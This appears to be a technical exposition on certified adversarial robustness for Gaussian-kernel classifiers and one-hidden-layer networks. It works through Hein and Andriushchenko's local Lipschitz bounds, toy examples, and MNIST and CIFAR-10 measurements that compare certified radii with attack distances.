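Their Theorem 2.1 holds for any classifier with continuously differentiable class scores. Let c be the predicted class at x. For each rival j, let mⱼ = f_c(x) − fⱼ(x) be the lead over that rival, and let Lⱼ(R) be the largest value of ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇fⱼ(y)‖_q over all y within p-norm distance R of x, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then no perturbation with p-norm below

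α = max over R > 0 of min{ minⱼ mⱼ/Lⱼ(R), R }

changes the predicted class. The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose a perturbation δ lets class j catch up with c, and write g = f_c − fⱼ. Then g(x + δ) ≤ 0, so g falls by at least mⱼ between x and x + δ.
2. Integrating the gradient along the segment between the two points gives the size of the fall: g(x) − g(x + δ) = −∫₀¹ ⟨∇g(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.
3. By Hölder's inequality, the integrand is never larger in absolute value than ‖∇g(x + tδ)‖_q ‖δ‖_p.
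4. If ‖δ‖_p ≤ R, the whole segment lies inside the ball, where the gradient's q-norm is at most Lⱼ(R). Hence mⱼ ≤ Lⱼ(R) ‖δ‖_p.

A perturbation that changes the class is therefore either longer than R or at least mⱼ/Lⱼ(R) long for some rival j. This is true for every R, so we can pick the R that gives the largest certified radius.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a shorter proof that requires the score to be Lipschitz continuous but not differentiable. It applies the rule m/L inside the ball, and it covers ReLU networks, whose scores have kinks. The same argument covers a weighted sum of Laplace similarities, which has kinks at the training points.

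### Choosing the ball

A larger ball covers more perturbations but may also include steeper parts of the score, so the slope bound Lⱼ(R) never decreases as R grows. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) relies on the same fact to search for the largest radius that still certifies. The certified radius is the smaller of R and the lead divided by Lⱼ(R). Because this quotient falls as R increases, the certified radius is largest when the two are equal, and Hein and Andriushchenko find that R by binary search.

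The toy classifier with training points at 0 and 2 shows the trade-off at x = −2, where its score is 0.135.

| Ball radius R | Steepest slope in the ball | Score divided by slope | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The result must be capped at R because the slope bound is guaranteed only within R of the input. Consider the same classifier at x = −0.2, very near the peak of the score, where the score is 0.891 and the slope is almost zero. With R = 0.01, the slope bound is about 0.013, and dividing the score by it gives about 67. Without the cap, this would be the certified radius, even though the decision boundary is only 1.2 away.

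A reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper remarked that adversarial examples exist even where the gradient norm is small, and wondered whether p-norms reflect visual similarity. The question about p-norms is fair, but the remark about gradients doesn't conflict with the theorem, which requires the gradient to be small relative to the top class's lead throughout the ball.

Local constants can certify a much larger radius than a global constant when a classifier is flat within each class and steep between classes. Suppose a score is 1 on one side of a boundary and −1 on the other, and falls linearly across a band of width 0.1. (Rounding the corners slightly would make it differentiable.) The slope in the band is 20, so the global constant certifies a radius of 1/20 = 0.05 for every input outside the band. For an input 3 units from the middle of the band, the slope is zero in any ball around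 the input that doesn't reach the band, so the theorem certifies a radius of 2.95. A steeper transition would shrink the global radius but barely change the local one.

The fourth step of the proof is loose even when we know the slope exactly, because it applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole length of the perturbation. The early part of the path lies in smaller balls, where the slope may be lower. If we bound the slope at each distance s by L(s) and integrate, the certified radius at x = −2 rises from 0.33 to 0.385.

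### Bounding the gradient of a Gaussian-kernel score

Finding the exact maximum slope of a trained classifier over a ball is another non-convex problem, so Hein and Andriushchenko derive an upper bound on it for ℓ2 perturbations. They leave other norms to future work.

Let βᵣ = α_cr − α_jr be the weight of training point xᵣ in the difference g = f_c − fⱼ. The gradient of k(xᵣ, y) with respect to y is −(y − xᵣ) k(xᵣ, y)/σ². Adding up these gradients and squaring the length of the sum gives

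‖∇g(y)‖² = (1/σ⁴) Σ βᵣβₛ ⟨y − xᵣ, y − xₛ⟩ k(xᵣ, y) k(xₛ, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of training points, including each point paired with itself. Each term contains an inner product and a product of two exponentials, and both change as y moves around the ball.

Hein and Andriushchenko's Lemma 2.1 gives the exact range of each of these two factors over the ball. The lemma is easier to follow in terms of the midpoint of xᵣ and xₛ. Let u be the distance from y to this midpoint, and let s be the distance between the two training points. Then

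⟨y − xᵣ, y − xₛ⟩ = u² − s²/4,

k(xᵣ, y) k(xₛ, y) = exp(−u²/σ²) · exp(−s²/(4σ²)).

Both factors depend on y only through u. If the midpoint is at distance D from x, then as y varies over the ball, u ranges from max(D − R, 0), when y moves straight towards the midpoint, to D + R, when y moves straight away from it. The inner product is largest when u is largest and smallest when u is smallest, and the reverse is true of the exponential factor.

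Proposition 2.1 combines the two ranges according to sign:

- If βᵣβₛ is positive, the term needs an upper bound. Take the largest inner product, and multiply it by the largest exponential if it is positive or by the smallest if it is negative.
- If βᵣβₛ is negative, the rest of the term needs a lower bound. Take the smallest inner product, and multiply it by the smallest exponential if it is positive or by the largest if it is negative.

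Multiplying each result by βᵣβₛ, summing over all pairs, taking the square root and dividing by σ² gives an upper bound on Lⱼ(R). The published version of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper is the one to implement, because the preprint omits the factor 1/σ² (2γ in their notation). With σ below 1, the omission would make the slope bound too small and could produce false certificates.

This calculation does not use the RKHS norm, although the squared norm of g is also a sum over pairs, Σ βᵣβₛ k(xᵣ, xₛ). The norm weights each pair only by how similar its two points are. Proposition 2.1 also multiplies by exp(−u²/σ²), which nearly eliminates any pair whose midpoint is several bandwidths from the ball.

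### Two training points, then three

We can apply the proposition to the toy classifier by hand. The score at x = 0 is 0.865. With σ = 1 and a ball of radius R < 1, there are three different terms.

- The positive point paired with itself has its midpoint at 0, so u runs from 0 to R. The term is at most R² · 1.
- The negative point paired with itself has its midpoint at 2, so u runs from 2 − R to 2 + R. The term is at most (2 + R)² exp(−(2 − R)²).
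- The mixed pair occurs twice in the sum. Its midpoint is at 1 and its points are 2 apart, so the smallest inner product is (1 − R)² − 1, which is negative. The product of the weights is also negative, and together the two copies add at most 2(1 − (1 − R)²) exp(−(1 − R)² − 1).

At R = 0.62 these bounds are 0.38, 1.02 and 0.54. They add up to 1.95, and the square root of that sum, 1.40, bounds the slope. Since 0.865/1.40 ≈ 0.62, this R is the best choice, and the certified radius is 0.62.

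The steepest slope in this ball is 1.04, so the bound is 34% too high. Most of the excess comes from the term that pairs the negative point with itself. For this term, the proposition uses the inner product at the left edge of the ball, y = −0.62, and the exponential at the right edge, y = 0.62, though no single y attains both values. The term's true maximum is 0.28, but the proposition counts it as 1.02 in the sum.

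| Input x | Angle formula, from the RKHS norm | Exact global slope | Proposition 2.1 | Exact local slope | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.267 | 0.330 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.752 | 0.713 | 0.619 | 0.757 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.460 | 0.361 | 0.461 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.092 | 0.0997 | 0.091 | 0.0997 | 0.1 |

At −2, in the flat region far from both training points, the proposition certifies 2.6 times the radius that the norm gives. In the other three rows it certifies a smaller radius than the norm, sometimes only slightly, and the norm also takes far less computation. An exact local slope would match or beat every other certificate in the table, so the smaller radii come from how the proposition bounds the slope.

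Adding a third training point at 10 with weight −1 reverses the comparison. The new point has practically no influence near x = 0, so the proposition still certifies a radius of 0.62 there. But it raises the squared norm from 1.73 to 2.73, which lowers the angle formula's radius from 0.75 to 0.57. Each additional distant point would lower that radius again.

### What term-by-term bounding costs

Hein and Andriushchenko call their bound "not very tight". They describe bounding the sum element by element as "quite pessimistic" and expect that better bounds are possible. The bound is pessimistic for two separate reasons.

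Splitting each term into two factors caused the trouble in the example, but we can avoid it. Both factors depend only on u, so each term is, up to a constant, the function (u² − s²/4) exp(−u²/σ²). This function rises until u² = σ² + s²/4 and then falls, so we can write down its exact maximum and minimum over any range of u. Using these values instead of the split bounds gives radii of 0.327, 0.757, 0.461 and 0.0997 for the four inputs in the table, each within 1% of the exact local radius.

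The other source of looseness remains after that repair, though two training points are too few to show it. In the true gradient, all terms use the same y, and terms of opposite sign partly cancel. The bound uses the worst y for each pair separately, so each term's excess is positive and the excesses add up. For a small ball, the total excess in the squared slope can grow in proportion to R times the square of Σ|βᵣ|. The excess disappears as R shrinks to zero, where the bound equals the gradient at x, but a classifier with large weights of both signs may allow only a tiny ball. The paper doesn't separate the two sources, so it is unknown how much each contributes on real data.

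The bound also takes a lot of computation. A model with n training points has n² pairs, which is 3.6 billion for 60,000 images, or half that if we use the symmetry between r and s. The sum must be recomputed for each test image, each rival class and each R in the binary search, whereas a norm-based certificate needs its double sums only once per model. Hein and Andriushchenko report that they evaluated the guarantees only for the best parameter settings because of the computation required.

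A reviewer of the Hein and Andriushchenko paper confirmed the proof of the theorem but did not check the proof of Proposition 2.1. The midpoint identities above are a short independent check, and they agree with the published formula.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Hein and Andriushchenko tested the kernel bound on MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained three Gaussian-kernel classifiers on the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class form of the logistic loss. The first had no penalty, and the second had the usual penalty on the squared RKHS norm. The third used what they call Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises differences between the class scores' gradients at the training points. They label the second model K-SVM, but with this loss it is kernel logistic regression rather than a support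 vector machine.

To set the bandwidth, Hein and Andriushchenko computed the mean distance from a training image to its 40 nearest neighbours and set γ to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 divided by the square of that distance, which makes σ 1, 0.71, 0.5 or 0.35 times the mean distance. The published results use the parameters with the lowest test error. The same parameters also performed best when they trained on 50,000 of the training images and validated on the other 10,000, which eases the usual concern about choosing parameters on the test set.

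An attack on each model gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It replaces the scores by their linear approximation at x and, for each rival class, finds the smallest ℓ2 change that closes the gap between the rival's score and the predicted class's score while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The solution changes the pixels in proportion to the gradient difference and stops each one that reaches black or white. Because the real scores are not linear, this change may undershoot or overshoot the boundary, so a binary search adjusts the size of the gap used in the linear problem until the perturbed image lies on the boundary.

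| Penalty | Test error | Average certified ℓ2 radius | Average ℓ2 attack distance | Attack distance divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 0.037 | 2.39 | 65 |
| RKHS norm | 1.48% | 0.058 | 1.91 | 33 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 0.045 | 3.12 | 69 |

For the model with the norm penalty, a perturbation the size of the certified radius, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about half a brightness step out of 255. A perturbation the size of the attack distance, spread the same way, changes each pixel by about 17 steps.

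Which model appears most robust also depends on the measure. The norm penalty gives the largest certified radius but the smallest attack distance. The bounds differ by factors of 33 to 69, so either order could be the true one, and these certificates can't rank the three models. The attack distances are not conclusive either, because the attack relies on a linear approximation at the original image. Yadav and colleagues now measure boundary distances with AutoAttack, whose main component takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient as it goes. Such an attack might well find shorter perturbations for the 2017 models.

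The kernel guarantees were also weaker than those for the neural networks in the same paper, which Hein and Andriushchenko attribute to the looseness of the kernel bound. This is plausible, since the kernel models resisted the attack well, but confirming it would require a tighter bound for the same models.

### The same theorem for a one-hidden-layer network

For networks, Hein and Andriushchenko bound the gradient by a similar double sum, this time over hidden units. Let uᵣ be the vector of input weights of unit r, and let vᵣ be the difference between its output weights for classes c and j. The activation function is a smooth version of ReLU, a(t) = log(1 + exp(10t))/10, whose slope a′(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−10t)) increases from 0 to 1. Then

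‖∇g(y)‖² = Σ vᵣvₘ ⟨uᵣ, uₘ⟩ a′(⟨uᵣ, y⟩) a′(⟨uₘ, y⟩).

Only the two slopes depend on y. Inside a ball of radius R, the input to unit r stays between ⟨uᵣ, x⟩ − R‖uᵣ‖ and ⟨uᵣ, x⟩ + R‖uᵣ‖. Proposition 2.2 takes both slopes at the upper ends of their ranges if the coefficient vᵣvₘ⟨uᵣ, uₘ⟩ is positive, and at the lower ends if it is negative. The slopes are never negative, so there are only two cases. The published bound is the square root of the resulting sum. (The preprint omits this square root too.)

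A unit that stays switched off throughout the ball has almost no effect. If its input at x is −0.5 and R‖uᵣ‖ is 0.2, the input never rises above −0.3 and the slope never exceeds 0.047, whereas a global bound has to allow for a slope of 1. The networks in the experiments have 1,024 hidden units and so about a million pairs, about 3,400 times fewer than the kernel bound requires for MNIST. With more layers, the method has to treat almost every path through the network separately, and the amount of computation rises quickly.

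Hein and Andriushchenko used these networks to measure how much a local constant improves on a global one. Their global bound on the slope of g is ‖v‖ · ‖U‖, where v is the vector of differences vᵣ, and ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of input weights can stretch a vector. This bound only has to be computed once for each pair of classes. The table below gives the average ratio of the global certified radius to the local one for networks trained without data augmentation or adversarial examples. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, are common ways to prevent overfitting.

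| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The global radius was smaller in every comparison. At a ratio of 0.69, using the local constant increases the radius by less than half, while at 0.13 it multiplies the radius by nearly eight. These ratios compare two computable upper bounds, so the exact constants could be closer together or farther apart. The global bound assumes that v points in the direction that U stretches most, while the local formula uses the actual inner products between units. Some of the gain probably comes from this difference rather than from restricting y to a ball.

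Local bounds also certified larger radii than global ones in later measurements on another network. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lip, a certified upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant that also handles deeper networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) compared Fast-Lip with a global bound on an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer. Against the second-highest class, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.42 with the local bound and 0.24 with the global one, while attacks succeeded at an average distance of 1.19. For ℓ∞ perturbations the relative gap was much wider, at 0.018 against 0.0016. These papers contain no comparable measurement for kernel classifiers. Hein and Andriushchenko's kernel results use only the local bound and don't include what the RKHS norm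 would have certified for the same models.

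## Why are the certified radii so small on images?

Attacks on the 2017 MNIST classifiers needed perturbations 33 to 69 times as long as the certified radii. Several separate losses can together produce a gap this large. We can measure most of them one at a time on an artificial training set simple enough to solve by hand.

### Sixty thousand equidistant points

Take n training points, each at the same distance D from all the others, and label half of them +1 and half −1. Let c = exp(−D²/(2σ²)) be the similarity of any two points, and let a Gaussian-kernel classifier interpolate the labels, which means that its score equals the label at every training point. The weights are yᵢ/(1 − c). To check this, note that the labels sum to zero, so the labels of the other points sum to −yᵢ, and the score at xᵢ is (yᵢ − c yᵢ)/(1 − c) = yᵢ. The squared norm is the sum of each weight times the score at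 its point, so

‖f‖² = n/(1 − c).

When the points are 4σ apart, c = exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003, and the norm is √n to within 0.02%. For n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, the norm is 245. The score at a training point is 1, so the normalised margin ρ is 1/245 and the certified radius is σ/245 ≈ 0.0041σ. All three formulas for the Gaussian radius agree at such a small margin.

How far away is the decision boundary? The obvious answer is 2σ, halfway to the nearest point with the opposite label, which would make the true distance 490 times the certified radius. But this ignores the other 59,998 points. Each has a similarity of only 0.0003 to x₁, yet a perturbation can move slightly closer to all 30,000 negative points at once while moving away from the positive ones. Suppose it moves a distance h towards the centre of the other points and a distance g in the direction that leads from the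 positive points to the negative ones. The combined pull of the other points, relative to the pull of x₁, is then about

c √(n/2) · (Dg/σ²) · exp(Dh/(√2 σ²)),

and the score reaches zero when this equals 1. The shortest such perturbation has h ≈ 0.75σ and g ≈ 0.52σ, and its length is 0.91σ. The gap is therefore about 220-fold. The midpoint becomes the nearest part of the boundary only when the points are roughly 7σ apart. At 8σ the boundary is 4σ away, the certified radius is still σ/245, and the gap is 980-fold.

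| What the certificate uses (points 4σ apart) | Radius at a training point |
|---|---|
| RKHS norm | 0.0041σ |
| Proposition 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko | 0.034σ |
| Exact global slope | at most 0.079σ |
| Exact local slope | 0.64σ |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.91σ |

The norm bounds the slope by 245/σ, about a thousand times the slope at x₁, which is 0.23/σ. In the middle of the cloud of points, where all the bumps overlap, the slope reaches 12.7/σ. Even an exact global Lipschitz constant must be at least this large, so it certifies only a small radius, although a perturbation of x₁ shorter than 0.91σ never gets near the middle. The norm bound is looser still because it includes the full contribution of the 59,999 bumps that have little effect near x₁.

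For the Laplace kernel exp(−r/ℓ), where r is the distance between the inputs, the norm has the same formula, with c = exp(−D/ℓ). But the certificate comes from the square-root bound, so the radius is ℓρ²/2 = ℓ(1 − c)/(2n), or about ℓ/120,000 when n = 60,000 and c is negligible. Doubling the training set halves the Laplace radius but reduces the Gaussian radius by 29%.

The example is unrealistic in two ways. First, sixty thousand equidistant points need 59,999 dimensions, and an MNIST image has 784. This has little effect on the norm, which is close to √n whenever the similarities between training points are negligible. Second, and more importantly, the labels in the example are unrelated to position, so every point needs its own bump, whereas real images of one class resemble each other. At the opposite extreme, if the positive points nearly coincide and so do the negative ones, the squared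 norm is about 2/(1 − c) however many points there are, and the certified radius is about 0.83σ. A real data set lies between these extremes, depending on how many of its images the classifier has to fit individually.

### What bounding terms one by one costs

Proposition 2.1 bounds the squared slope pair by pair. In the example, this gives a certified radius eight times as large as the one from the norm, but only a nineteenth as large as the one from the exact local slope.

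The weights have the same sign in half of the pairs and opposite signs in the rest. At x₁ the terms almost cancel. Their absolute values sum to about 3,200/σ², but the terms themselves sum to 0.054/σ². The bound loses this cancellation because it uses a different worst position for each pair. In a ball of radius 0.034σ, the small errors add up to a slope bound of 29/σ, although the true slope there never exceeds 0.3/σ.

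Computing the exact range of each term removed nearly all the looseness with two training points, but with 60,000 equidistant points it raises the radius only from 0.034σ to 0.037σ. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from ignoring cancellation between terms, which no bound on individual terms can recover. This supports Hein and Andriushchenko's explanation of their weak kernel guarantees, although the balance between the two sources of loss may differ for real digits, whose classifiers have unequal weights.

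### Hard and mislabelled examples

Suppose two training points at distance s have opposite labels, and the classifier fits them with scores of +1 and −1. The score changes by 2 over a distance s, so by the norm bound, 2 ≤ ‖f‖ s/σ, or ‖f‖ ≥ 2σ/s. The simplest certificate, σρ, is then at most s/2 at every input whose score is 1, no matter how far that input is from the pair. For example, a single mislabelled near-duplicate at distance 0.1σ limits the radius to 0.05σ at all of these inputs.

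The Gaussian norm also penalises sharp detail far more than a limit on the slope would. For a long ripple of a given height, halving the wavelength from 2σ to σ doubles the slope but multiplies the norm by about 1,600. The norm grows this much because it penalises derivatives of every order, and Hein and Andriushchenko point out that penalising the higher ones is irrelevant to robustness. A classifier needs this sharp detail to fit an exception inside a region of the other class.

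Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, prove a lower bound on the norm when labels are noisy. They say that a function overfits if it classifies every training point correctly and does so with a score above some fixed t on at least a fixed share of them. (Without the condition on t, one could shrink the norm at will by scaling the function down.) If the label is not fully determined by the input, then with high probability every overfitted function in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel satisfies

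‖f‖ > A exp(B n^(1/d)),

where d is the input dimension and the positive constants A and B depend on t.

The proof uses a limit on what functions of bounded norm can fit. A function that overfits has zero loss on the training set, but its expected loss on new data can't be zero, because the labels are noisy. This gap is possible only if the fat-shattering dimension of the function class, a standard measure of its richness, is at least proportional to n. For functions of norm at most R, that dimension grows no faster than the d-th power of log R. So log R must grow at least like n^(1/d), which gives the bound.

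Almost exponential growth in the norm would shrink the certified radius almost exponentially, but in high dimensions the bound's exponent barely increases with n. For d = 784, n^(1/d) is 1.014 at 60,000 images and 1.017 at 600,000. Unless B is very large, the theorem therefore predicts no noticeable growth in the norm on data sets of realistic size. The growth could be faster if images effectively occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

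Belkin and colleagues generated points in 50 dimensions from two classes that were almost perfectly separable along one coordinate, and trained Gaussian-kernel classifiers until they made no training errors. Randomising the labels of 1% of the points increased the classifiers' norm by more than a factor of ten, but they still achieved the optimal error rate on test data. When the classes overlapped so much that the best possible classifier would err 15.9% of the time, extra label noise had little effect on the norm.

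Real data showed the same pattern. On MNIST, whose labels are nearly always clear, 1% label noise increased the norm significantly. On TIMIT, a speech data set on which the best systems of the time had error rates above 30%, even 10% noise changed the norm only marginally. Belkin and colleagues consider the norms of their interpolating classifiers underestimates, because the linear equations for the weights are poorly conditioned.

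If the norm grows tenfold, the certified radius shrinks tenfold at any input whose score stays the same. The true distance to the boundary need not shrink there at all, since the extra norm may come from sharp exceptions elsewhere. The change may not show up in test accuracy either. On MNIST without added noise, the Gaussian classifier that interpolated the labels exactly had a test error of 1.24%, and stopping training early lowered it only to 1.21% at best. Choosing a model by its test error could therefore easily lead to a needlessly large norm.

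Noise also drives the growth of the norm in theory for related models. Without noise, the target function fits all the data, so if it belongs to the RKHS, the interpolating function of smallest norm can't have a larger norm than the target. *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry* (2019) uses this fact and adds that the norm is hard to control when there is noise. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) finds that, with noise, the norm grows in proportion to the number of samples. (This probably refers to the squared norm, in which case it matches the growth for equidistant points.) In classification, the norm may grow even with clean labels. Belkin and colleagues note that a label function jumps between classes and so never belongs to the RKHS of a smooth kernel, so the norm of the interpolating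 function diverges as data accumulate.

The Laplace kernel fits noisy labels more easily than the Gaussian kernel, and a Laplace classifier can change sharply with little increase in norm. In the experiments of Belkin and colleagues, a Laplace kernel took 4 passes through the data to fit MNIST with the true labels and 7 with completely random labels. A Gaussian kernel took 20 passes with the true labels and 873 with random ones.

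### Why a wider kernel doesn't help much

The Lipschitz constant of the Gaussian feature map is 1/σ, so doubling the bandwidth would double every certified radius if the norm stayed the same. But a wider kernel makes the training points more similar to each other, and the classifier then needs larger weights to tell them apart. For the equidistant points, the simplest radius is

σ√((1 − c)/n).

As σ grows, 1 − c approaches D²/(2σ²), and the radius levels off at D/√(2n). The table shows the effect of changing only the bandwidth for a fixed set of n = 60,000 points.

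| Bandwidth σ | Certified radius | True distance to the boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| D/8 | 0.0005D | 0.5D | 980 |
| D/4 | 0.0010D | 0.23D | 220 |
| D/2 | 0.0019D | 0.0092D | 4.9 |
| D | 0.0026D | 0.0037D | 1.5 |
| Very large | 0.0029D | 0.0029D | 1 |

The certified radius grows less than sixfold from the first row to the last, while the true distance shrinks by a factor of 173. The certificate becomes exact because the classifier has become fragile. With a very wide kernel, the score is almost linear across the cloud of points, and a linear score that fits 60,000 arbitrary labels has to be steep. A small ratio between attack distance and certified radius is therefore not evidence that a model is robust.

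The table covers only training points, so it doesn't show a drawback of narrow kernels. A test image lies some distance from every training image, and at a distance of 3σ the similarity is 0.011. If only one training image is that close, the test image's score is about 0.011, and its certified radius is 90 times smaller than the training image's.

In practice, people choose the bandwidth for accuracy. Belkin and colleagues chose σ = 5 for MNIST by cross-validation, with pixels between 0 and 1. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured distances between images of different classes in a subset of 10,000 MNIST images. The nearest image of another class was between 3.03 and 10.18 away, or 0.6 to 2 bandwidths. If the images were all equally far apart at this spacing and had arbitrary labels, the boundary would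 be very close to them. But the 2017 attacks on MNIST classifiers, some of whose kernels may have been narrower, found boundaries at average distances of 1.9 to 3.1. Real digits that are close together tend to have the same label, so the classifier doesn't have to be nearly as steep.

The example may also help explain why Cranko and colleagues found the norm bound loose for random Gaussian-kernel classifiers. They built each classifier from 100 MNIST images with random weights between −2 and 2, and set the bandwidth to the median distance between images. For equidistant points with σ = D and weights that sum to zero, the norm bound exceeds the steepest slope by at most 14%. This suggests that much of the looseness came from their Lipschitz constant rather than the norm.

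### How far apart the classes are

The distances between images of different classes limit the certified radii. If a classifier labels two images of different classes correctly, their certified radii can't add up to more than the distance between them, so at least one radius is at most half that distance.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports ℓ∞ distances measured on the full training sets. Its smallest distances are lower than those of Risse and colleagues, as expected with more images to compare. The last row of the table gives half the smallest ℓ2 distance, divided by √d to convert it to ℓ∞.

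| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ2 distance between classes (Risse and colleagues) | 3.03 | 3.61 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ distance, same images | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ distance, full training set (Yang and colleagues) | 0.737 | 0.212 |
| Usual ℓ∞ attack size | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| √d | 28 | 55 |
| Half the smallest ℓ2 distance, converted to ℓ∞ | 0.054 | 0.033 |

The classes are far enough apart in ℓ2 to allow much larger certified radii. On MNIST, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 1.5, about 26 times the largest average radius that Hein and Andriushchenko certified for a kernel classifier (0.058). Most images are farther from the other classes than the closest pair, so the gap is even larger for a typical image.

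Yang and colleagues prove that separated classes always permit a robust classifier. If the classes are at least 2r apart, let

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / (2r).

Moving x by t changes each distance by at most t, so f has Lipschitz constant 1/r. At any point of either class, one distance is zero and the other is at least 2r, so |f(x)| ≥ 1. The rule m/L therefore certifies a radius of at least r. This proof uses only a global constant, so neither the data nor the basic rule forces the radii to be small. But the theorem assumes that we know exactly where each class lies, and it doesn't show how to learn such a function from samples.

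With a finite training set, the same argument certifies the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Its certified radius is half the difference between the distances to the nearest training images of the two classes. At an MNIST training image, this radius is at least about 1.5 if the measured separation holds. But Belkin and colleagues report that nearest neighbours are less accurate, with a 4.6% test error on MNIST with 15,000 training images, compared with 2.1% for an interpolating Gaussian classifier.

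*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about the data by a different method. It computes the smallest error any classifier could have on a given set of images under attack. For CIFAR-10, this minimum stays at zero until the ℓ∞ attack size passes 0.2, more than six times the usual 0.031. But robustness depends on more than the distance between classes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared several altered versions of MNIST and found that robustness was slightly higher on the original than on a smoothed version whose classes were farther apart.

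### The cost of measuring in ℓ∞

Converting the radii to ℓ∞ divides them by √d, which makes small radii much smaller. On MNIST, the best average radius falls from 0.058 to 0.002. The closest classes are 0.737 apart, and half that distance is about 180 times the converted radius.

Even a perfect ℓ2 certificate would lose much of the ℓ∞ separation between MNIST digits. Two digits can differ in a few pixels that switch from black to white. About nine such switches give an ℓ2 distance of 3.03 and an ℓ∞ distance close to 1. Changing every pixel by only 0.108 also gives an ℓ2 distance of 3.03, so an ℓ2 certificate covers either both changes or neither.

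An ℓ∞ attack of the usual size, 0.1, can have an ℓ2 length of 2.8, so an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 2.8 to cover it. Two images of opposite classes that are less than 5.6 apart can't both have that radius, however good the classifier is. An ℓ∞ guarantee at 0.1 for both images therefore has to come from a proof that works with ℓ∞ directly. On CIFAR-10, the usual attack has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, which is just below half the smallest distance between opposite-class images (3.61), so an ℓ2 certificate could still cover it.

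### Which losses a better proof could remove

| Cause | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The norm counts variation far from the input | 160-fold (0.0041σ against 0.64σ) | Proof |
| Bounding pairs separately loses cancellation | 19-fold (0.034σ against 0.64σ) | Proof |
| The steepest local slope applies to the whole path | 1.4-fold (0.64σ against 0.91σ) | Proof |
| Fitting noisy labels raises the norm | More than tenfold for 1% noise, on synthetic data | Function near the exceptions, proof elsewhere |
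| A wide kernel needs larger weights | Boundary moves from 0.5D to 0.003D | Function |
| Conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ | Up to 28-fold on MNIST and 55-fold on CIFAR-10 | Proof |
| Classes are a limited distance apart | Radius of about 1.5 on MNIST and 1.8 on CIFAR-10 for the closest pairs | Data |

The sizes in rows 1–3 and 5 come from the equidistant points and would differ on real images. They also can't be multiplied together, because a certificate uses either the norm or the pairwise bound. Noisy labels belong in both categories. A classifier that fits a mislabelled image really does have a boundary close to that image. But the certificate also shrinks everywhere else, and a proof that used only the neighbourhood of each input could avoid that.

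## Are kernel classifiers as fragile as their certificates suggest?

Attacks can help show how much a small certified radius is due to a loose proof and how much to a fragile classifier. If strong attacks succeed only with perturbations far larger than the certified radius, most of the gap is probably due to the proof.

### Early attacks on support vector machines

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, trained support vector machines on two small tasks, telling the digit 4 from the digit 5 in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to length 1. To attack the classifiers, they searched for short perturbations that brought the score to zero. For comparison, they measured the average ℓ2 distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other class.

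| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: attack distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic kernel | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic kernel | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |
| Average distance to the other class | | 0.72 | | 0.39 |

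Every classifier was fragile on the photographs. The largest attack distance, 0.06, is less than a sixth of the distance to the other class, and a better attack could only lower it. On the digits, the narrow Gaussian kernel's attack distance of 0.32 is close to 0.36, the value for a boundary halfway between each image and the nearest image of the other class. The digit result is less certain because, as Fawzi and colleagues point out, their attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation.

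The narrower Gaussian kernel did better on both tasks, although its feature map has the larger Lipschitz constant. Fawzi and colleagues attribute this to the narrower kernel's greater flexibility. They prove that an accurate linear classifier can't be robust when the two classes have nearly the same average image, and that the corresponding limit for quadratic classifiers depends on second moments, which often differ more between the classes. They conclude that a more flexible classifier can be more robust.

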